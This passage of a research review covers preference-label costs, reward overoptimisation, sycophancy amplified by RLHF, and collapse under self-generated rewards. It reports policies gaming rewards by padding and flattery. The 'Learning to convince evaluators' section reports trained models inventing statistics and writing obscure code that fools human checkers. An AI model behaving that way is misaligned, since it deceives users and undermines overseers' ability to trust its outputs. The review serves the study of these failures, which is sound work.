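Companies that buy preference data face the same problem on a larger scale. Lambert describes a small contract as one costing about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, and he thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never contributes to a final model. The labels also work best when they are on answers from the model family being trained, so a new model may need a new contract, whereas a company can rerun an AI labeller on the new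 model's answers.

### The computation behind a free label

Writing the answers usually costs much less than judging them. Banerjee and colleagues spent $1,068 on their helpfulness data, of which $16 paid for writing roughly 105,000 conversations with pairs of answers and the rest for judging them. The judge gave 32 verdicts on each pair, and the majority decided the label. On average, 92% of the verdicts on a pair agreed with the majority, so using a single verdict would have saved about $1,020 and changed roughly one label in 12.

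Extra verdicts can make labels worse. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 chains of reasoning for each order of the answers and averaged the results, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

A majority vote over final answers requires the policy to generate many answers to each prompt. Generating 32 answers of 500 tokens to each of 10,000 prompts takes 160 million tokens, which would cost about $94 at the $0.59 per million that Banerjee and colleagues paid for Qwen3-32B's output. At the same price, a reasoning model that generates 10,000 tokens per answer would cost about $1,900, and each further pass through the prompts would cost that much again. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, so a vote among those adds almost no cost. Confidence rewards are also nearly free, because the policy computes the probabilities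 as it generates each answer. A probe on a frozen copy of the model requires running that copy once over each answer.

ICM, the search for labels that predict one another, is the expensive exception. Wen and colleagues found that it needed an average of 2.0 iterations per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on mathematics. But to score one proposed label, the model has to recompute the probability of every label already in the set. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the set contains n/2 labels on average during a search over n items. With k iterations per label, the total number of forward passes, in which the model processes a prompt once, is therefore about

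k × n × n/2 = kn²/2

Labelling 256 items this way over two iterations takes about 65,000 passes through the model, and doubling the number of items quadruples the work. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia H200 processors. Bootstrapping, in which the model's labels from one round become examples for the next, labelled 1,000 items from the same data set in about 40 minutes. Its computation grows only in proportion to the number of items. A version with fewer examples in the prompt took a few minutes.

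Wen and colleagues' variant for long conversations avoids the quadratic growth by fine-tuning copies of the model. With five groups of data and three rounds of relabelling, it takes 15 fine-tuning runs to relabel the groups and three more to update the main model. All of these runs come before training a reward model or policy.

The developer has to pay for that later training whatever the source of the labels. In Wen and colleagues' full training run, the assistant trained on ICM's labels learned faster (2.5 times as fast on chat prompts), which could offset some of the cost of the labels.

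### A budget for 10,000 pairs

The budget below excludes the cost of obtaining prompts, engineers' time and all training after the labels are finished. One person labels each pair, at $1.30 for a crowdworker or $16 for an expert. The model judges give 32 verdicts per pair, at the token prices Banerjee and colleagues used. For a model judging its own answers, the budget uses their rate for an 8-billion-parameter model and assumes the same number of tokens.

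For bootstrapping and ICM, each pair becomes two opposite claims, which makes 20,000 items. The budget assumes that an H200 rents for $3 an hour and that "hours" means three hours for each ICM search over 256 items. Every approach also includes a check in which three people label the same 500 pairs. They are crowdworkers unless experts supplied the original labels.

| Source of labels | Labels | Human check | Total |
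|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $160,000 | $24,000 | $184,000 |
| Crowdworkers | $13,000 | $1,950 | $14,950 |
| ICM with a 70B model, in batches of 256 | $2,800 | $1,950 | $4,750 |
| Bootstrapping with a 70B model | $160 | $1,950 | $2,110 |
| A separate 32B model as judge | $102 | $1,950 | $2,052 |
| An 8B model judging its own answers | $14 | $1,950 | $1,964 |

The separate judge is about 130 times cheaper than crowdworkers before the cost of the check is included, and about seven times cheaper after. People account for 95% of the cost with the check, so halving the price of computation would save about 2% of the total. If only experts can judge the answers, the check alone costs more than having crowdworkers label all 10,000 pairs.

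The ICM figure depends on splitting the data into batches. Labels in different batches don't have to predict one another, so two batches could be labelled according to different concepts. By the quadratic formula, a single search over all 20,000 items would take about two years on four H200s and cost about $220,000, more than the experts would. The items also wouldn't all fit in the model's prompt, which held about 160 examples in Wen and colleagues' Alpaca experiments.

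A developer with a fixed budget can buy many more model labels than human ones, so it may be better to compare datasets of equal cost than datasets of equal size. Banerjee and colleagues did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For $100, they could buy 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 model-labelled ones. At every budget up to $1,000, the model-labelled data did at least as well as any human source on helpfulness. At $13,000, human data overtook it on helpfulness for two of the three models, but did not catch up on summaries. By then, adding more model-labelled data had stopped helping, usually after the first few hundred dollars.

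The experiment compares complete data sets, not just labels. The model-labelled answers came from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and the policies learned to imitate the winning answers before training on preferences. Some of the advantage may therefore come from distillation. Another model graded the results, and neither task tested honesty or harmlessness.

### Why people still have to check

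A self-generated reward cannot be used to detect its own failure. If a judge overrates flattery, its scores rise as the policy flatters more, and scoring the outputs again with the same judge only repeats the error. A rising reward also gives no warning of collapse. In their failed run of ICM, Shrivastava and colleagues could see the labels getting worse only because they had reference labels to compare them with.

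Warning signs that are easy to measure help, but they are not enough to decide when to stop training. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on too much model-labelled data began to stop mid-sentence. For one model, the share of unfinished answers rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as its win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79%. In another case the share moved by only one percentage point, and the sign did not work for models trained on human-written summaries, which often lack a final full stop. They advise running a full evaluation when the share rises sharply, but not treating a flat share as proof of safety.

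The number of pairs a check needs depends on the size of the failure. If about 70% of labels are right, a random sample of 500 pairs measures that share to within about four percentage points, and 2,000 pairs to within about two. Fifty pairs would usually reveal a fall as large as the one in the failed ICM run, from 75% to 46%. Small samples can also expose a large bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with and without markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often.

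Rare failures are harder to catch. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 500 has a 39% chance of including a dangerous one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 answers. An average can also hide a failure in one category. When Li and colleagues had people check 500 pairs in each main category, GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels were right 59% of the time overall, but 78% on open questions and 48% on multiple-choice ones. Checking four categories at the prices in the budget would cost $7,800.

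Model labels need this attention because, by a rule of thumb from the publisher Manning, human data has high noise and low bias, while model-labelled data has low noise and high bias, which more labels cannot remove. The rule understates the bias in human labels, which can share a preference for flattery, so the budget includes a check for them too.

A more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a reward model that agreed with people on 77.9% of pairs produced a worse summariser than one that agreed on 74.2%. Developers therefore need people to judge the trained model's behaviour too. Lee and colleagues collected about 18,000 human ratings of individual answers to compare their policies. Choosing when to stop training took much less human effort. They picked four versions with high rewards, had a model compare those versions' answers with the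 starting model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves.

Written principles do not remove this work. Wen and colleagues say that even if ICM labelled which answers follow a principle, people would still need to confirm that the model interprets the principle as intended. They suggest scalable oversight, in which models help people evaluate other models, for work that people struggle to judge alone. That help also requires computation and needs to be checked.

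### When the signal is wrong

Li and colleagues' experiment shows how a cheap signal can do harm while appearing to succeed. After training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, their model won more human comparisons, largely because of its style, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. They traced the fall mainly to less correct and less truthful answers. The test had only 240 prompts, so the fall was 11 answers and could partly be chance. When they had the labeller compare answers with known solutions on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and added training on harmful requests, the number of satisfactory answers rose to five above the starting point. The new labelling cost ¥0.35 per prompt instead of ¥0.32, but it also required known solutions, which questions of value rarely have.

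Human labels can also make a model worse, especially when a developer buys too few. One of Banerjee and colleagues' models won 41% of comparisons on summaries before any training. It won only 20% after training on $300 worth of human-labelled pairs, and it needed $7,800 worth to return to its starting win rate. Training on human preferences inferred from Reddit votes left all three models less helpful than before.

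No one has published a price for the damage from a widely used model with the wrong values. In the budget above, replacing crowdworkers with a model judge saves about $12,900. If fixing a failure after release would cost $1 million, that saving is worthwhile only when the cheaper labels raise the chance of failure by less than 1.3 percentage points. A check of 500 pairs is far too small to measure a difference that small.

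## How do models game rewards learned from human labels?

A reward learned from human labels can be wrong in two ways. The reward model may mispredict what the annotators would have preferred, usually because an answer is unlike any they compared. Or it may correctly predict that they would prefer a worse answer, because it flatters them or because they miss its mistake. In both cases, a policy can raise its reward without behaving any better. More labels reduce the reward model's prediction errors and average out the annotators' random slips, but they don't correct a bias that most annotators share.

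### Training too hard on an imperfect reward

Measuring the damage from a reward model's errors takes many human judgements, because people have to rate the policy's answers throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained a policy on a proxy's scores and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

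At first both scores rose. Later the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which is overoptimisation. To describe the pattern, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting distribution by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where the starting policy has a reward of zero. Here α and β are numbers fitted to the results, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The true reward at a distance of 1 is α, and β sets how quickly further movement stops paying off. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero when log d is 0.7/0.3, so the true reward peaks at a distance of about 10.

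| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |

At a distance of 28, the policy is no better than when it started. You can't detect this from the proxy's score, which keeps rising roughly in proportion to the distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy can learn to reward length itself, and the policy then pads its answers past the point where length helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen trained policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

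Larger proxies had smaller values of β. In the example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak to a distance of about 20 and raises the reward at the peak from 3.1 to 5.0. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but they can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4's comparisons are used in place of the true reward.

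### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave a higher true reward and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't. The researchers couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of the number of labels.

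Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They repeated the experiment with newer models, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 labels. In their theory, the most that a policy can gain from M labels is

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, σ is how widely the true reward varies between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because training resembles picking the best from a batch of random candidates. The best of a million is better than the best of a thousand, but not by much. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 labels to a million raises it by only 41%.

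The formula also implies that the amount a developer can safely let the policy move grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Allowing less movement than this misses improvements that the labels could support, and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

In the experiments, the best true reward rose about as slowly as predicted. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well as one based on the square root of log M, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. When Aouad and colleagues added random errors to the labels, so that about a third differed from the gold model's actual preference, more labels still helped at a similar rate. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written instead of training a policy, and they used no human labels.

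### What a reward model gets wrong

The errors of a reward model trained on real human labels are harder to count, because the labels also contain errors. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) studied a small open reward model before and after it was trained on 160,800 pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. Training raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%, so it still scored the rejected answer higher on 26% of pairs. On about 8% of all pairs, the model had agreed with the annotator before this training but disagreed afterwards.

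Some of those disagreements are probably the annotators' mistakes. Revel and colleagues also had the pairs judged for helpfulness and harmlessness by GPT-4 Turbo, which agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. If these annotators were about as consistent as InstructGPT's, each would disagree with the majority on about 16% of pairs. A reward model that always predicted the majority view would then contradict about the same share of the labels, which is more than half of the 26%.

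Training taught the reward model much of what the developers intended. Other features being equal, it scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. It still favoured eloquent text, though the bonus fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Tone also affected the scores, and rewriting answers to sound more positive often increased the reward model's disagreement with annotators. The reward model had only 435 million parameters, so a larger one might make fewer of these errors.

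The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why superficial features persist in learned rewards. A reward model has to reduce many values to one number, which tends to preserve easily detected features, such as length and deferential formatting, better than subtle ones. It can then be easier for a policy to raise its reward by adding those features than by improving its answers.

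Correcting for one such feature may not prevent overoptimisation. For example, a developer can add a correction that removes the advantage of longer answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction of this type changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but did not reduce overoptimisation and might have worsened it. One possible reason is that training increased other features that the reward overrated. The paper also found that smaller models relied more on length.

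### Penalties, fresh labels and ensembles

The KL penalty is the standard defence against a reward model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whether or not the penalty was used. They caution that other training settings might give a different result. A developer who relies on the penalty also has to choose its strength without knowing where the true reward peaks.

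Staying close to the starting model is not always safe either. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) analyse a toy problem with three possible answers. The data contain many comparisons involving a good answer but only one involving a bad answer. If the good answer's true score is one point higher, the bad answer still has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, DPO makes the bad answer more likely. They prove that in some problems of this type, DPO and several related methods have at least a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best achievable reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. For DPO, this holds at any strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

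A good answer can also lose one of its few comparisons by chance, and training can then damage a starting model that was already as good as possible. The researchers' method gives less weight to labels on rarely compared answers, and it beat DPO by up to 13 points on a standard test of chat models. The method is designed for errors caused by too few comparisons, so it offers no obvious protection against a preference that appears throughout the data.

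A more direct remedy is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues advised after the Pong experiment. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with new labels and a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by

β · d · log k

In the earlier example, covering the distance of 10.3 in four rounds instead of one would raise the true reward from 3.1 to 7.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Each round also costs money, and the annotators may be judging answers from a policy that has already learned to appeal to them. Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds often stabilise rather than remove the blind spots that a policy and its evaluators share.

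Developers can also train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. Suppose three models score a strange answer at 3.0, 0.5 and 0.4. Training on the lowest score removes most of the reward for exploiting the first model's error. This works only if the models make different errors. If all three learned from labels that favoured padding, each could give a padded answer a high score. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that such ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. In the title of one cited paper, Eisenstein and colleagues state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

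### When people prefer to be agreed with

All these remedies try to bring the reward closer to what annotators would choose. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between what people choose and what they really want is a separate source of overoptimisation, which their experiments could not capture. They mention a robotic hand from the early work on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball, because the people whose choices trained the reward model could not tell the difference.

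Flattery is the best-studied case for language models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of the Anthropic data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

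Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, so the labels rewarded both honesty and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions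 got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, but they had no internet access to check the facts.

Training on these preferences increased some forms of flattery but not others. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answer was less likely to adopt a user's mistaken beliefs as the number of candidates grew. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their preferences. Some flattery was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too. The reward model had learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness.

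Newer evidence suggests that the bias in human labels is weaker than this work might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a model to grade how far each answer supported the user's claim, and checked a sample of the grades against human judgements. Their measure is the share of pairs where people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share where they chose the less agreeable one.

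| Claim by the user | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In the Anthropic data, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, the preference was stronger when the user was wrong about such matters. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study diverse values and drew annotators from five countries, people slightly preferred answers that did not support invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this to mean that the bias depends on who gives the labels and what they are asked to do. They add that even warranted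 agreement can cause trouble, because a reward model may learn that agreeing is good in general.

### How training magnifies a small bias

A weak bias in the labels can produce a strong bias in the policy, as in the poem example. In the Anthropic data, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. A reward model that turned those odds into a score gap would score the more agreeable answer higher by log(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. A policy that agrees with false claims 20% of the time, if trained fully on that gap with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, would end up agreeing with them about 90% of the time. This estimate is rough because the gap includes cases where agreement was right and ignores every other feature of the answers.

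Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when training makes a model agree with a false belief more often. The ideal policy weights answers exponentially by score, so agreement becomes more common whenever agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. With light training this amounts to comparing their average scores, but with heavy training a few answers with very high scores can decide the outcome.

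Suppose a policy agrees with a false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. Every correction scores 1, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3, so corrections score far higher on average. With the penalty's coefficient at 1, training reduces agreement from 50% to about 30%. With the coefficient at 0.25, training favours the rare answers that score 3 so strongly that the policy agrees 97% of the time. A developer who tested only the lightly trained policy would conclude that the reward discourages flattery.

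Shapira and colleagues tested several models and data sets and found that rewards often favoured agreement with the user, and that the policy's behaviour shifted as a result in every set-up. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common during training. This would leave any flattery already in the starting model. Their analysis also concerns prompts where the user's belief is false, so applying it requires a way to recognise false beliefs, which is difficult for disputed questions about values.

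In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, after it became excessively flattering. OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term preference signals, which Shapira and colleagues cite as consistent with their own explanation. Users' ratings are one such signal, because people can rate an answer long before they find out whether its advice was good. The person giving the rating is also the one being flattered. The Chatbot Arena results are consistent with this, although who votes is not the only difference between that data set and the others.

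To reduce the bias, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and giving less weight to pairs in the data that reward unwarranted agreement. To identify those pairs, developers have to judge which claims are valid. An easier remedy is to change the reward model's prompt. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation, the Claude 2 reward model selected less flattering answers, but it still performed much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

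Better training data would not remove every cause of unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a description of the user directly before a question raised the rate of such agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

### Learning to convince evaluators

People can also reward a wrong answer because they believe it is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes such mistakes more common. The tasks were reading comprehension and programming questions with known correct answers. The results therefore concern values only indirectly, but they matter for honesty because a model that argues well for a false answer leaves people worse informed.

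In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on a reward model learned from judgements of such arguments, and another on a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, and paid them more for correct decisions.

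For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This substitute reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

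| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

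Training barely improved the accuracy of the answers. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent as long on the trained models' answers as on those from before training, and slightly longer in programming, so they had not become careless.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently than the original, which sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The original model's clearer program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

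Giving annotators more time may not prevent this gaming. One of the reading rewards came from people who judged arguments with no time limit, and it still produced a misleading model. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe on the model's activations. Their probe did little better than chance, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

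Other models could instead help evaluators by breaking a task into parts, writing harder tests, criticising an answer or arguing against it. Wen and colleagues favour this approach but point out that few studies have tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. Testing it on questions of value would also be harder. In these experiments, the researchers could see the problem because they checked answers against a key. Without one, the rise in approval would have looked like progress.

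## How do models game rewards they generate themselves?

A reward model trained on human labels usually stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can raise its score only by writing different answers. Many self-generated rewards are computed from the policy's own probabilities, so each update to the policy changes the reward too, and the policy can also raise its score by becoming more certain.

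Suppose a policy tells a user that a weak poem is brilliant, and assigns each word of that answer a probability of 0.9. If the confidence reward is the average log-probability, the answer scores −0.11. Training that raises those probabilities to 0.99 raises the reward to −0.01, although the answer has not changed. Majority voting has a similar weakness, because it gives the full reward to a policy whose answers all agree, whether they are true or false.

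### How voting turns a lead into near-certainty

Take a policy that answers one question many times, and let p be the probability it gives to the most common final answer. With a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for the others, the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the majority answer's probability by e^(1/β) and the others' by 1. Dividing by the new total gives

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / [p · e^(1/β) + (1 − p)]

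The odds, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β). With β at 1 and p at 60%, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.1, which raises the probability to 80%. If the next round starts from the new policy and measures the KL penalty from that policy, the probability rises to 92%, and after a third round to 97%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so if the leading answer is wrong and the right one has the other 40%, the right answer falls to 20%, 8% and then 3%.

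Whether voting helps overall depends on how often the leading answer is right. For example, a policy might face 100 questions with two possible answers each, and start by giving the leading answer to each question 60% of the time. If the leading answer is right on 70 questions, the policy's average accuracy rises from 54% and levels off at 70%. If it is right on only 30, accuracy falls from 46% towards 30%. In both cases the policy learns nothing new and its reward rises by the same amount.

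He and colleagues prove that repeated rounds push the majority answer's probability towards 1, provided that the leading answer never changes and each update makes real progress. If every round reaches its ideal policy, the probability left for other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, or 0.37 when β is 1. In practice, updates go only part of the way to that policy. If each covers a tenth of the distance, the probability left for other answers shrinks by about 6% per round, again with β at 1. They only sketch a proof for most of the other rewards, and self-certainty needs a separate argument.

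To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, sampling 1,024 answers at each step. On every problem, the most common answer at the start made up only 7% to 15% of the samples. After 50 steps, that same answer made up 98.5% to 99.8%, so a small initial lead was enough for it to displace almost all the others.

### Early gains and later collapse

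In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with majority voting as the reward matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five self-generated rewards and varied four training settings, and performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

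Two common precautions did not prevent the collapse. Sampling more answers per problem, which should make the majority vote more reliable, sped it up. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. By the formula above, the ideal policy can still multiply the odds by e^200 at that coefficient, so the penalty hardly limits sharpening. A penalty measured from the original policy with β at 1 would hold the 60% answer at 80%, but it would limit useful gains just as much.

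The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers, so the policy became confident and very brief. The two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, so the policy could raise them by repeating predictable text. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly.

Self-certainty did much worse in *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with self-certainty as the only reward. Within 60 steps, the entropy of the model's predictions fell from 2.4 to 0.08, and its answers shrank from about 990 tokens to templates of about 100. Its accuracy on school mathematics eventually fell to zero. Accuracy fell more slowly on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that He and colleagues used, which kept 81% of its peak accuracy after 200 steps. The choice of model therefore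 probably explains part of the difference between the two papers' results.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report two more runs, on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in which self-certainty rose while accuracy on mathematics problems fell to zero.

The same pattern appears in programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with four confidence rewards. One version solved 16.6% of the test problems after 30 steps, slightly more than the 15.4% that a model trained on real test results solved after 100. All four versions then levelled off or got worse, and the one trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Over the first 100 steps, the four versions' answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while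 the answers of the model trained on test results stayed at about 5,300. Starting with a confidence reward and switching to real test results partway through was not significantly better than using test results from the beginning.

Sharpening each problem separately cannot explain a fall in accuracy to zero. If the leading answers never changed, accuracy would level off at the share of problems where the first majority vote was right, as in the example with 100 questions. So the leading answers must have changed for the worse, which the theorem assumes does not happen. This probably happened because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, and a policy that gives the same answer to every problem always matches the majority vote. A result from Joarder and colleagues fits this explanation: when they rewarded only agreement between answers, the policy wrote longer and longer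 text that ended in the same few results.

Fixing the labels in advance does not make long training safe either. In an extreme test, He and colleagues took one vote on each of 1,024 problems and updated the policy 1,024 times on the resulting rewards. The policy came to agree with every vote, but its accuracy on all three competition sets fell to zero. Shrivastava and colleagues avoided a fall in accuracy by fixing the labels, but they made only one or two passes through the data.

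### The starting model and the amount of data

He and colleagues conclude that the timing of collapse depends mainly on the starting model, particularly on whether it is more confident when it is right. With majority voting, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 and the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B by step 200. A version of the Qwen model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, stayed stable throughout. Greater size did not help, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed sooner than the one with 1.7 billion.

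The reward and the task matter as well as the starting model. When Jin and colleagues trained the stable model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on code with confidence rewards, its answers shrank to about a seventh of their original length.

He et al. suggest using the time a model takes to collapse as a quick test of whether it will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that lasted longer when trained on majority voting also gained more from training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the true answers would give, so detecting it requires an answer key, although they say the test needs no true answers.

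Training on small data sets was much less likely to cause collapse. When He and colleagues trained a policy for 600 steps, it collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems three times, with the same result. The policy trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 512. They think it became more certain about those 32 problems without changing much in general. Self-generated rewards are therefore better suited to adapting a model to a small set of questions it is about to answer than to training on large ones. For example, training on 40 competition problems raised accuracy on those problems and on another competition without a collapse.

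More surprisingly, the small data set helped even when its labels were wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on them made the model more confident in those wrong answers but also more accurate on two competitions. Earlier, they had trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. Its answer changed between right and wrong on only three, and on the other 22 it became more confident in its answer, whether right or wrong. But training on one problem with a wrong answer could correct the model's answer to a different problem.

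### Can wrong votes give useful training?

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model's parameters, and each training step adds up the gradients from a batch of problems. They found that, at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest comes from the other problems' gradients, so a wrong vote has little influence even on its own problem.

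The effect of wrong votes depends on whether their errors add up. Suppose 100 wrong votes each push the model one unit off course. The total is about √100, or 10 units, if they push in unrelated directions, and 100 units if they all push the same way. The useful parts of the gradients share a direction, so they grow faster than unrelated errors as the batch gets larger. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared direction starts to dominate at about 50 problems, well below the 256 in each training batch.

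In the first batch of that model's training, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems. Across five models, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error.

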